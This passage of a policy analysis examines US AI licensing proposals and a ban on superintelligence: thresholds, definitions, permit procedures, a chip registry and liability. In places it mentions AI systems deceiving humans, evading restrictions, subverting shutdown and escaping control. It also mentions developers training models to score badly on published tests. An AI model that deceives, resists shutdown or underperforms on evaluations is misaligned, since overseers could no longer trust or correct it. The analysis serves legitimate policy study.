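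In this example, the panel grants the training permit on condition that Larkspur stays within 5 × 10^24 operations and lets outside evaluators test the model before the run ends. If the panel had refused, Larkspur could have appealed to a board and then to the courts. Larkspur still needs a deployment permit to release the model. If it gets a permit to release the model to a group of hospital researchers and later wants to sell to the public, it must apply again, because the act requires a new application for a substantial change in users.

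At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, leaving 1,500 chips idle during the 60-day wait would cost about $4.3 million, compared with about $7 million for the whole training run. A sensible developer would avoid this by applying for Tier 3 permits before training began. The 80% trigger might therefore lead to many applications for models that never came near it.

### How the scoring could go wrong

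The act lists what the agency must score but not how many points each item is worth or what total an applicant needs. The agency would set both by rule and revise them later. Mowshowitz objected that high scores on some items could make up for a failure on another, and wanted more of the items to be plain requirements. Suppose the agency gave up to ten points for each of the eight items in a training plan and set the pass mark at 60. A company with full marks on seven items and none for preventing escape would score 70 and get its permit. The agency could prevent this by setting a minimum score for each item, but the act does not require it to.

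He was also uneasy about scoring an applicant's reputation, because an administration could use the score to refuse a company whose owner it disliked, and newcomers have no reputation. But he acknowledged that if the agency must approve everyone who meets the written requirements, careless or hostile developers will find ways to meet them on paper, and the agency will have to make the rules stricter for everyone to compensate. He didn't resolve this. A licensing statute probably cannot avoid some discretion, but it can require the agency to give written reasons for each score, so that favouritism is easier to see.

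The act's licensing scheme is poorly suited to models with open weights, which anyone can download. Deployment applicants earn points for tracing how people use the model, monitoring it and shutting it down if necessary. A developer that has published the weights can do none of this, and users can remove the safety training. Mowshowitz concluded that the agency could not reasonably approve a high-concern model with open weights, regardless of the act's wording. But the act forbids automatic refusal and requires the agency to weigh the benefits of open development against the risk that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model. This looks like a political compromise, and it would leave open-source developers unsure whether the agency would approve their models.

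### The fast track for low-risk systems

Developers of specialised systems could use a fast-track form of less than two pages. The act's examples of such systems include self-driving cars, navigation, fraud detection, weather forecasting, economic forecasting, recommendation engines, search engines and image generators. Fast-track applicants, researchers and open-source projects would pay no application fee.

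The list sorts systems by use, but the danger comes from their capabilities. Jules Robins, a reader who answered Mowshowitz's request for comments, gave the example of a company that says it is building a model to predict supply and demand. To do that very well, the model would have to forecast much of what happens in the world, and training it might produce abilities far broader than its stated purpose. An agency could guard against this by limiting the short form to systems that are below a certain size or trained only on narrow data. This would exclude a general-purpose model sold as an economic forecaster while still allowing a weather model to qualify.

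### How close the highest tier comes to a ban

Tier 4 is the closest the act comes to prohibiting superintelligence, and the act leaves most of it for the agency to write. The agency would have 12 months from enactment to define an extremely high-concern system, and 30 months to set requirements for deploying one. The agency would have to consider whether the system's architecture is fundamentally safe and whether mathematical proofs show that the system is robustly aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its developers intend. It would also consider whether the system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction, to replicate by itself, or to speed up science and engineering enough to endanger national security.

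Mowshowitz answered no on all five points for any system in this tier, though he allowed that new methods might one day provide a proof. If the agency treated the points as conditions, it could never approve a superintelligence, because a system that outperforms people at most mental work could almost certainly speed up science. Companies would then face a ban in practice, even though Congress had not written one.

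However, the act only requires the agency to consider these points. An administrator who thought one system safe enough could approve it, or define the tier so narrowly that the system fell outside it. A standing ban would not give officials this discretion. The requirements also apply to deployment, so a company that wanted a superintelligence for its own use might need only the ordinary Tier 3 permits to train it. There would be no Tier 4 in the first months after enactment.

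The act would also let the agency tighten its rules freely but require special findings before relaxing them, according to a reader's comment on *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a copy of Mowshowitz's essay on another site. Chilson called this a one-way ratchet. It would make a strict Tier 4 definition hard for a later administrator to loosen, but it would also make a mistaken 10^24 threshold hard to correct.

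### The chip registry

The act would set up a registry of high-performance AI hardware. According to Chilson, anyone who bought, sold, gave away, received, traded or transported even one covered chip without the required form would commit a crime.

In a 2025 appeal for funds, Jason Green-Lowe, the center's executive director, argued for tracking chips on the grounds that the government had no list of the country's data centres. If the government decided to halt advanced AI research, Green-Lowe wrote, it would first need at least several months to hire experts, agree on standards and find out who owned what. Although the center was not asking for a ban on superintelligence, the registry may be the part of the act most useful to one, because officials cannot stop a secret training run if they don't know where tens of thousands of chips are.

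Mowshowitz asked what would count as high-performance hardware. The definition matters a great deal when the penalty is criminal, because loose wording could cover the graphics cards in home computers. Robins raised the possibility that developers may learn to train frontier models on ordinary machines spread across many places, which a registry of special chips would miss. Mowshowitz expected such training to remain inefficient for some time at the scale of dangerous models.

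### Who pays for the damage

The civil liability rules would impose a duty of care on AI developers and let both the government and injured people sue. Liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness, although the act makes an exception for good-faith errors. Courts could add punitive damages. A developer could not defend itself on the grounds that its model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen the model's misalignment.

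Liability would also be joint and several, so victims could collect the full amount from any one of the responsible parties. If a model developer, a small company that makes a plug-in for the model, and a user together caused $2 billion of damage, and the plug-in company had only $5 million, the victims could recover everything from the developer, which would then have to pursue the others for their shares. This would stop a large company from avoiding liability by leaving the risky part of a product to a partner that can't pay for the damage.

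Green-Lowe argues for liability because the government will never know as much about a model as the company that built it, so even a company with a permit should have a financial reason to use what it knows. Mowshowitz supported the principle but suspected that the act went too far. The rules may still be too weak for the worst risks. A company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little more reason to prevent a $500 billion catastrophe than to prevent one just large enough to bankrupt it. Nobody would be left to sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Compulsory insurance helps when damages exceed a company's assets, up to the limit of the policy, but only prevention helps with extinction.

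### The dispute with Chilson

Chilson argued more broadly in Reason that the act was shockingly authoritarian. He said it would regulate everything from weather forecasting to weapons, and would make open-source projects identify every user and check that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe replied in a letter to the editor that the act explicitly exempted benign systems such as weather models, that open-source projects would pay no application fees, and that regulators would have to treat them fairly. He also disputed Chilson's account of how long the emergency powers would last.

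Green-Lowe has the stronger argument on weather forecasting, though a form of up to two pages is not quite an exemption. His answer on open source relies on a fee waiver, which doesn't address Chilson's complaint about tracking users. The scoring rules for weights and deployment do reward applicants for knowing who their customers are and tracing how those customers use the model.

Chilson also said that the act would exempt the administrator from the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel an agency's rule by joint resolution. This is an exaggeration, because Congress could still cancel an urgent rule, although the agency could bring it into force without the usual delay. The next clause is the more serious problem. An agency normally cannot reissue a cancelled rule in substantially the same form, but under the model act a rule would count as different if it changed one material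 threshold or consequence by at least 20%. If Congress cancelled a threshold of 10^24 operations, the agency could reissue it at 1.2 × 10^24, or even at 8 × 10^23, which would be stricter than the rule Congress had rejected. Mowshowitz, who defended much of the act against Chilson, thought that this clause should be removed.

The reader who described the ratchet counted at least 50 measures that seemed to have no precedent in federal legislation, and thought that so many untested ideas gave the statute too many ways to fail. This is a strong practical objection, because an agency defending dozens of new powers in court at once may have little time left to review models.

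Another commenter on the same page asked why the act had no plan for diplomacy, since other countries could build what America forbade. Green-Lowe answered that domestic rules would make treaties easier to negotiate and that better security would slow the leak of American technology to China. He also saw only a very small chance that a recklessly built superintelligence would still adopt its creators' values and China was also close enough behind to overtake America during three extra weeks of testing. The delay could be longer than three weeks, however, since a permit decision under the 2024 act could take 60 days, and a model needed several permits.

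### The Responsible AI Act of 2025

The center published a rewritten version, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2025. Green-Lowe described it as more "Republican-friendly", relying more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy and administrative law. The Center for AI Policy (2025) said the act would apply only to the largest general-purpose systems, exempting narrow AI and any developer that spent less than $1 billion on training.

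| | 2024 act | 2025 act |
|---|---|---|
| Where duties begin | Training run of 10^24 operations | $1 billion spent on training |
| Permits described | Hardware, training, weights and deployment | Deployment |
| Who examines a system | Panels of agency judges with technical evaluators | Private auditors, whose work the agency reviews |
| Chip reporting | Every transfer of a covered chip | Wholesalers that sell at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter |
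| Suits by injured people | Allowed | Only for groups with at least $1 billion in tangible damage |

At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion buys about 7 × 10^26 operations on the chips in the earlier example, or roughly 700 times the old Tier 2 threshold. Larkspur would have no obligations under the new act. As computing gets cheaper, a threshold fixed in operations covers more developers, while one fixed in dollars lets developers train more capable models without supervision.

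Under the new procedure, an independent auditor would have to confirm that a developer had adequate safeguards against catastrophe. A smaller agency, the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audit and could demand further safeguards or block deployment. Green-Lowe argued that auditors who test models by invitation have little bargaining power, and that many get only a preview version and too little time. A legal requirement would strengthen their position. But auditors would still need clients, so the procedure's effectiveness would depend heavily on whether the agency had the staff to spot a lenient audit.

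The most serious loss for a ban on superintelligence is control over training. The center's descriptions of the 2025 act mention permits only for deployment, so a company could apparently train a superintelligence and use it internally without a permit. The act kept emergency powers and security standards for data centres.

Green-Lowe attributed these limits to what congressional aides were willing to discuss. When his staff raised a ban or pause on superintelligence, they got "blank stares" and the meeting soon ended, but proposing mandatory audits got them invited back. He conceded that the new policies could not permanently stop anyone from deploying superintelligence, and he thought a global moratorium would probably protect people better if governments could enact and enforce one. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) still described the act as roughly the "minimum set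 of policies" needed for a reasonable chance of survival.

### What became of the center and its ideas

The Center for AI Policy ran out of money soon after publishing the new act. In May 2025 it had about $150,000 in reserve and needed at least $133,000 a month to keep its ten-person team. Green-Lowe said that several of the main funders of AI safety work had turned it down, some because they no longer thought politics was a promising route. *AI Policy Weekly #77*, published in the center's last normal week of work before it closed, reported that a staff member had just finished estimating what the model act would cost the government and companies.

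Chilson noted in 2024 that the first act had no sponsor in Congress. Neither version became a bill. The center had more success with small changes. Green-Lowe said that after more than 400 meetings with congressional staff, three offices had accepted its edits to their own AI bills. The edits included wider powers for a safety office and rules to keep safety officials financially independent. None of those bills passed. Green-Lowe would not name the offices, so outsiders cannot trace the wording.

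In August 2026 the Trump administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for developers of the most capable models but declined to publish it (Center for American Progress, 2026). Under the model act, companies and the public could have read the agency's rules, although critics feared that the act would give officials too much discretion.

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, resembles the 2025 model act in two respects. First, it sets its higher tiers partly by spending. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a "large" developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months, and a "very large" one at least $10 billion. Second, the very large developers, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace The FRONTIER Act* puts at roughly five companies, would have to retain an independent verification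 organisation to assess how they manage catastrophic risk. This second resemblance may be a coincidence, since many people had proposed outside audits by then. These organisations would need a licence to carry out assessments, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act*, but the bill's tiers would not require developers to obtain a licence before training a model.

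## Defining what is banned and what needs a licence

The statute's definitions determine whether a company needs a licence or can never get one. Drafters can use three kinds of trigger in these definitions. A compute trigger applies when a training run uses more than a set number of operations. A capability trigger applies when a system can do certain things. An intent trigger depends on what the developer is trying to build or what the system is for.

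Officials can apply these triggers at different times. A business plan may reveal a developer's intent before the developer buys any chips, and the developer knows a training run's planned compute before the run starts, but officials can apply a capability trigger only once there is a model to test. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill, both use compute to identify advanced AI and capability to define superintelligence.

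Neither bill makes much use of intent. A rule against training any system for the purpose of creating superintelligence would cover a small, clever project that used too little compute to attract attention. But intent is hard to prove. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have predicted such AI in the coming years, but predicting it doesn't show that a company plans to build it. A company could also evade the rule by having its lawyers rewrite a project's stated purpose, and the rule wouldn't cover a developer who built a superintelligence by accident. Intent works better as a supplement, for example in a licence application that must state what the planned model is supposed to do.

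### How the two bills define superintelligence

S. 2938 defines a superintelligence by three characteristics: it can operate autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments, it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across most domains or tasks, and it can potentially modify its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight". A system must have all three, so one that outperformed every scientist alive but could not modify itself would fall outside the definition. This does little harm in S. 2938, which uses the term only to direct research. In a ban, it would let a developer avoid the prohibition by showing that its system lacked any one of the three.

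Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by contrast, a system needs to meet only one of two tests. The first compares it with people. The second is whether it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' summary of 3 September gives overthrowing or undermining the US government as an example.

| | Ban bill, summary of 3 September 2026 | Ban bill, text of 23 September 2026 as reported | S. 2938 |
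|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | Matches or exceeds | Exceeds | Matches or exceeds |
| Breadth | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | Most domains or tasks | Most domains or tasks |
| Other test | Or can disempower humanity | Or can destroy or disempower humanity | And has autonomy and potential for self-modification |
| Compute line for advanced AI | None given | 10^25 operations or more | More than 10^26 operations |

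The disempowerment test could cover a system that is worse than people at most things. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Ganglani, 2026) gives the example of a narrow model that can design a pathogen, but this probably stretches the test too far. The Associated Press report *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (ABC News, 2026) describes a system able to "plan and execute" humanity's destruction or disempowerment. A program that only designs molecules does neither, although the bill's separate provision on precursor characteristics might ban it.

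### From "match or exceed" to "exceed"

The comparison with people seems to have narrowed within three weeks. Sanders and Casar wrote "match or exceed" in their summary of 3 September, but all three press accounts of the text published on 23 September describe a stricter test. ABC News and Roll Call use "exceeds", and *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The sponsors may have meant this from the start. On the day of the summary, Sanders's office also issued a statement about systems that "surpass human intelligence", which Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quoted.

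Changing the test from "match" to "exceed" matters for systems at about the human level. Under a "match" test, a prosecutor could have treated Greg Brockman's remark that Astra might count as artificial general intelligence almost as an admission by OpenAI. If the system must exceed people, OpenAI could agree that Astra equalled them and still deny that it was a superintelligence.

The definitions do not specify which people a system must match or exceed. Suppose testers try a model on 100 kinds of mental work, and it beats a typical adult on 85, a typical professional in the field on 55, and the best specialist on 8. It exceeds human performance on most tasks by the first two comparisons but not the third. Scientific American uses "superintelligence" in the third sense, for a system better than the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains. A court would have to choose between these meanings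 unless Congress did so first, and the choice would affect which systems are covered much more than changing "match" to "exceed" would.

The choice of tasks also matters, because if 30 of the 100 tasks involve programming, a model that is good at programming will look more general than it is. Speed matters as well. A model that is only as accurate as an accountant but finishes in a minute arguably exceeds the accountant's performance. If speed counts in this way, few systems would match people without exceeding them, so dropping "match" from the definition would exempt very little.

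### Systems that someone could easily modify

A ban that covered only what a system "exhibits" would be easy to evade. A developer could train a superintelligence, add a layer of software that made it refuse hard problems, and say truthfully that it did not exhibit superhuman performance. S. 2938 and the September summary of the ban bill close this gap by including systems that somebody can easily modify to exhibit the listed abilities. Press accounts of the later text give the definition without this wording, though they may have shortened it.

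The statute needs a way to measure "easily". At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million. If another 10^23 operations of fine-tuning would add the missing abilities, that would cost about $139,000, a thousandth of the original amount, and most people would call it easy. Another 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $42 million and amount to building a new model. Congress could draw the line at one per cent of the original training compute, or about $1.4 million in this example. That threshold would not cover changes that need almost no training, such as giving the model better tools, so the statute would have to mention those separately.

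How easily a model can be modified also depends on who has the weights. A customer who can only query a model over the internet cannot retrain it, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can. Ease of modification can also change after release. A company might lawfully publish a model in January, and in October a researcher might discover an easy way to make it far more capable. The model would then meet the definition even though the company had done nothing more. A fair statute would judge the release by the methods known at the time and require the company to act once it learned of the new one, though there may be little it can do about weights it has already published.

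### Precursor characteristics

Precursor characteristics are meant to give warning before a system reaches superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the ban bill, now numbered S. 5493, defines one as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. They include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers, and the traits that Casar highlighted in September, such as deceiving humans.

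*Reason* reports that nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of these traits, and that internal use counts as deployment. This puts precursor systems in the prohibited class.

Reason objects that the bill would therefore ban the leading models already in use. Its best evidence is the statement in the sponsors' September press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". It also cites an estimate, published in early November by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Reason concedes that people could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that "automate" has no such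 qualifier.

A company's lawyers could reply that the bill's reference to automating "the process" of AI research means the whole process from idea to finished model, and that a press release does not bind a court. But the phrase could also cover any substantial part of the process, and few companies would risk prison on the narrower reading. The objection is even stronger for hacking and deception, because leading models can already do both in some circumstances. Reason is probably right that the bill as written covers existing frontier systems.

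Ganglani makes almost the opposite complaint. He argues that no current model meets the bill's definition of superintelligence, so the law bans "a destination" and enforcement depends on forecasting. His evidence is that the best models still fail at tasks a competent intern can do. That does not settle the question, since a system could fail at many ordinary tasks and still beat people at most others. The two critics disagree partly because they are writing about different clauses: the main definition may well cover no system today, while the list of precursors covers many.

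The bill forbids possession and internal deployment as well as development, so it could cover people who build applications on top of AI models, even if, as Ganglani says, they are not its target. A small firm that downloads an open-weight model capable of deceiving people would possess a system with a listed trait. The Atomic Energy Act also bans possession, but that ban affects few small firms because few have a reactor.

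The sponsors' summary suggests a gentler approach, in which developers would repair a precursor system and give up only a superintelligence. It has the new department supervise the "removal of dangerous capabilities", such as subverting shutdown commands, and the "destruction" of superintelligence. A flat ban on possession makes this difficult, because a company can't repair a model it isn't allowed to have. Congress could resolve the conflict by moving precursor systems to the licensed class. A developer that found one of the traits would then have to stop, report it and get permission before continuing. Today's leading models would need licences instead of being banned. The drawback for supporters of a strict ban is that an official could grant permission too readily.

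Casar now also wants a narrower law. In an interview released on 11 November, he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, should be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican votes. Such a bill would need to define recursive self-improvement. The present bill uses the term only once and doesn't explain it, according to Reason.

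Self-improvement would be hard to define because it comes in degrees. Ganglani's mildest example is software that automatically tries different settings for a training run, which engineers have used for years. At the other extreme, an AI system designs, trains and tests its successor with nobody checking the work. One possible rule would require a named employee to review and approve each new version before the system could start on the next. Inspectors could check the records, but they couldn't easily tell whether the employee had understood the approved version.

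### Counting the operations

A compute trigger avoids most of these arguments because it uses a number. Take a model with 400 billion weights (which engineers also call parameters) and 15 trillion tokens of training data. The rule of thumb gives

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

The ban bill's pause would stop this training run, which is well over the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations. S. 2938 would not apply, because the run uses about a third of that bill's threshold of 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 for anyone to download, took about as much computation to train.

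Developers of the leading models seldom publish their training compute, so counts of the models above each threshold depend on outside estimates. In mid-2025, these estimates put more than 30 models above 10^25 and only a few above 10^26, and both counts have since risen. The lower threshold therefore covers many models that people have used for years, while the higher one originally covered only the largest new projects.

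S. 2938 defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Under a literal reading, no advanced system exists until the training run has passed that threshold, yet a company counts as a developer once it takes steps to start such a run. A licensing statute could avoid this confusion by applying to any run that the developer intends or should expect to exceed the threshold. It would also have to cover runs that exceed the threshold unexpectedly.

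### How a fixed line goes out of date

If better training methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of r each year, then after t years the ability needs

C(t) = C(0) / r^t operations.

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations when the statute passes, and r is 3. After three years it takes 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24. The training run then needs about 1,100 chips for three months instead of 30,000, and costs about $5 million instead of $139 million, even if chips get no cheaper. The developer needs no licence under either line.

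Threefold a year is an assumption. It is close to past estimates for language models, but those estimates had wide margins of error, and the rate differs between abilities. The result depends heavily on it:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after 3 years | Needed after 7 years | Time until the ability slips below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.3 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^23 | 3.3 years |
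| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 2.1 years |
| Fivefold | 8 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^21 | 1.4 years |

The seven-year column matches the duration of the S. 2938 programme. Under the middle assumption, by the end of those seven years a developer could reach the original ability with less than 1/2,000 of the compute that brings a model into the programme.

Whether Congress should raise or lower the compute threshold over time depends on the threshold's purpose. It has to fall as methods improve if it is meant to catch a particular dangerous ability. A threshold meant to identify the world's most advanced models, whose abilities nobody has seen before, should rise as the largest training runs grow. A licensing statute for superintelligence mostly has the second purpose, since a superintelligence is likely to appear first in one of the largest runs. But once someone has built one, other developers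 will be able to repeat the work with less compute each year, and a permanent ban must stop them too. Each reduction in the threshold also means that more projects need a licence, until the agency is inspecting thousands of harmless projects to find a dangerous one.

### Compute that the count may miss

The factor of 6 in the rule of thumb is the sum of about two operations per weight per token to run the model and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Some newer ways of making models more capable rely heavily on running the model, and a badly drafted definition would leave those operations out.

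Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-weight model adds reinforcement learning on 25 trillion tokens of the model's own attempts at tasks. Producing the attempts takes 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 2 × 10^25 operations, and training on them takes another 6 × 10^25. With the original 3.6 × 10^25, the total is 1.16 × 10^26, which is over the S. 2938 threshold. If the developer leaves out the operations used to produce the attempts, the total is 9.6 × 10^25, just under the threshold. The Senate text of S. 2938 does not settle whether those operations count. It defines computing power to include resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" models, which would help the government argue that they do, but it counts only the power with which a system "was trained".

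Distillation is a bigger gap. A developer trains a small model, the student, on text written by a larger one, the teacher. Training a student with 50 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^24 operations, which is below both lines. If the teacher has a trillion weights, writing those tokens takes another 2 × 10^25, and counting those operations would put the student over the ban bill's line. Also counting the teacher's own training run would put it over both. However, that rule would also cover a school project that trains a model on a few hundred chatbot answers. A statute could count the teacher's training only when its output makes up a large share of the student's data.

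A training threshold does not count inference compute, the operations used to run a finished model. The 400-billion-weight model uses about 8 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. Its owner could let it work on a hard problem for 10 million tokens, which takes ten thousand times as many operations, or run a thousand copies and keep the best result. The system may then solve problems it failed before, even though its weights have not changed. Capability tests should therefore specify how much compute testers can use, because a model that looks harmless with little compute might look dangerous with more.

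Companies might also divide a training run between them. Three firms could each add 4 × 10^25 operations to the same weights, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26, without any of them reaching 10^26. S. 2938 deals with this fairly well because its threshold applies to the system rather than the firm, and its definition of a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system. The third firm would struggle to argue that it had no duties. Sanders and Casar say the ban bill would punish anyone who tries to circumvent its pause or prohibitions, which would cover a deliberate split. An agency would still need records showing where each firm got its starting weights.

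### Who may change a trigger

Someone has to revise these numbers. S. 2938 lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of an advanced system by rule, but the rule has no effect until Congress approves it by joint resolution. Like an ordinary law, the resolution must pass both chambers and then be signed by the president or get enough votes to override a veto. The secretary can therefore do little more than send Congress a well-researched proposal. The plan the secretary must send to Congress has to take account of "algorithmic efficiency", which allows for improvements in methods, but the number itself still can't change without legislation.

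This protects developers from an agency that wants to expand its own reach, but Congress may take years to act, and the table shows how much can change in two years. The 2024 model act instead had its administrator review the thresholds every year. Congress could also require in the statute that the thresholds fall by a fixed proportion each year unless the agency decided to keep them unchanged and published its reasons. That schedule could be wrong, since nobody knows the future rate of improvement.

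The definition of superintelligence calls for more caution. If the agency could narrow it by rule, as the model act allows for Tier 4, an administrator who disliked the ban could repeal most of it without asking Congress. An agency that could widen the definition could turn ordinary developers into criminals. S. 2938 gives the secretary no power to propose changes to its definition of superintelligence. A ban could do the same, but let the agency decide which tests show that a system meets the definition.

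### Bright lines and flexible standards

Lawyers distinguish bright lines, such as a speed limit of 70 miles an hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. In these bills, the threshold of 10^26 operations is a bright line, while "could lead to" superintelligence is an extremely loose standard.

Developers can plan around a bright line, such as a compute threshold, and courts can apply it quickly. Developers can also stop just below it. A standard is harder to evade and doesn't need updating, but people may not know whether they have broken the law until a judge tells them. That is a serious defect when the penalty is prison, because the Constitution requires a criminal law to give fair warning of what it forbids. The compute threshold is better suited to deciding who must apply for a licence, because a mistake there means some paperwork and delay for a harmless developer,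 or a smaller project that goes unexamined.

The statute can't use compute to define what is banned, since a training run of 10^27 operations might produce a mediocre model. But the agency could make the capability standard more precise by publishing tests. It could, for example, adopt 200 tasks covering a wide range of mental work and presume that any system that beats a typical professional on more than 100 is a superintelligence. A developer could challenge the presumption, but would have to keep the system switched off until the challenge was decided.

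With only that number, a developer might cross the line before anyone knew. The agency could add a warning level at 80 tasks, where training must stop until officials approve the next stage. How much this helps depends on how fast scores rise. If a model gains ten tasks between tests, training will probably stop at the warning level, well below the ban. If it gains 30, it could go from 75 to 105 before the next test, and the warning would never be triggered. More frequent tests would help, and so would a lower warning level, though a lower level would also stop more models that would never have reached the ban.

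Publishing the tasks would give developers fair notice, but it would also let them train a model to do badly on those tasks and well on everything else. The agency could publish the kinds of task and the pass marks while keeping the questions secret. Developers would know what the law forbids, although they couldn't work out their model's exact score beforehand.

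## How licences are granted, refused and withdrawn, and who is exempt

A developer whose planned model falls into the licensed class needs to know what it has to prove, how long the agency may take, and whether it can go ahead if the agency doesn't answer. These rules can matter as much as the definitions, because a strict definition achieves little if an unanswered application automatically becomes a licence after 30 days.

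### Burden of proof and missed deadlines

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 by default puts the burden of proof in a formal federal agency hearing on whoever is asking for an order. A company that wants a licence therefore has to show that it qualifies, and an agency that wants to revoke one has to show why. This rule suits a radio station, whose business changes little after it gets a licence. It suits AI development less well, because a developer and its regulator learn most of what they know about a model after training starts, when the burden has already moved to the agency. Congress can change the default only by writing a different rule into the licensing statute.

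Congress also has to decide what happens if the agency doesn't act on an application in time. Until 1962, a new drug application took effect after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acted. In 1960 and 1961, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Congress then changed the law so that nobody could sell a new drug until the FDA approved it, and in 2016 it made a similar change for new industrial chemicals.

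If Congress sets a deadline but no consequence for missing it, courts usually let the agency decide late, as the Supreme Court did in *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986). The application stays pending, and the company can ask a court to order a decision.

Under a ban on superintelligence, an unanswered application to train a model should count as a refusal, because nobody can undo a dangerous training run by objecting afterwards. A three-month delay that left 30,000 chips idle would cost the applicant about $130 million at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, though renting the chips out in the meantime would reduce the loss. Congress could require the agency to refund its fee when a decision is late, or to publish a list of overdue decisions.

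### From plan to revocation

The following sequence is one workable arrangement, which combines features of the proposals and of older licensing laws.

| Stage | What the company or agency must show | If the agency misses its deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Plan before training | Company states the compute, data, purpose and expected abilities | Training may not start |
| Approval to train | Company shows that the run should stay out of the prohibited class and that its weights will be secure | Training may not start |
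| Checks during training | Company reports test results at each pause | Training continues after a clean result and stays stopped after a warning |
| Approval to release | Company shows that the finished model is safe for its intended users | No release |
| Renewal | Company shows that the earlier findings still hold | Licence expires, unless the agency grants a short extension |
| Suspension | Agency shows reasonable grounds to suspect danger or a breach | Suspension ends after a fixed period |
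| Revocation | Agency proves the danger or breach | Licence remains in force unless suspended |

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, if a company applies for renewal on time, its licence for a continuing activity does not expire until the agency decides. The second reactor at Indian Point, north of New York City, ran for about five years after its original 40-year licence was due to end, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was still considering the renewal. If an AI agency issued short training licences to make a company justify each new stage, the company could likewise keep training past the end of its licence by applying for renewal on time. To prevent this, Congress would have to override the rule expressly, because a later statute changes the Administrative Procedure Act only if it does so in plain terms.

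The same Act requires an agency to give a licensee written notice and a chance to put things right before it starts to revoke a licence, unless the violation was wilful or public health or safety requires faster action. A dangerous training run would probably qualify for an exception, but a company could spend weeks arguing that its run was not dangerous. The licensing statute could avoid this delay by letting the agency suspend the licence first and hold the hearing afterwards.

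Revocation can take years without such a power. In October 2020 the FDA proposed to withdraw Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, after a large trial failed to show that it worked. The manufacturer contested this, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023, a delay in which an AI company could train several new models.

### The ban bill's pause and charter

Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, nobody could apply for a licence until the pause on advanced AI ended. Stan reports that the new department would have to be fully staffed first. That is stricter than the earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, which required only a regulator that was "up and running" with rules and a review process.

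"Fully staffed" is a poor legal test for ending the pause, because large agencies always have vacancies. A company could claim the pause was over when 95% of the posts were filled, and an opponent could claim it wasn't. Congress could instead end the pause once the Senate had confirmed a secretary, the main rules were in force, and the department had hired a stated number of technical examiners. The secretary would then publish a certificate so that everyone had the same date.

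Setting up a new regulator takes a long time. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013, which took effect in January 2014. If an AI department also took 30 months to issue its rules, and the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, an ability that needed 10^26 operations at the start of the pause would need about 6.4 × 10^24 by the end. That is below the bill's threshold of 10^25, so companies outside the pause could lawfully reach it unless the model had one of the precursor characteristics. The threshold would therefore need to fall over the course of a long pause.

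The charter required after the pause would cover a whole company, much as a national bank's charter does, while the bill's plans and approvals cover particular models. The department could use the charter to check once, rather than for every model, who owns a company, whether it can protect its weights, and whether it can pay for damage. But revoking a charter would shut down everything the company sells, including models that hospitals and banks rely on. Officials would hesitate to do that over one bad training run, so the department would also need power to suspend a single project.

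Approval to train is the least clear stage. The department would write its rules with scientific and technical advice from a new board, according to Roll Call, but the rules would require final approval only before public deployment. Before development, a company would have to submit a plan, but it might not need permission to carry it out. If the department could not reject the plan, a chartered company could start training the next day, and the department could stop it only by finding a breach of the ban or the charter. The department might close this gap by rule, but a later secretary could reopen it, so Congress should put the requirement for approval to train in the statute.

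### S. 2938 and the New York bill

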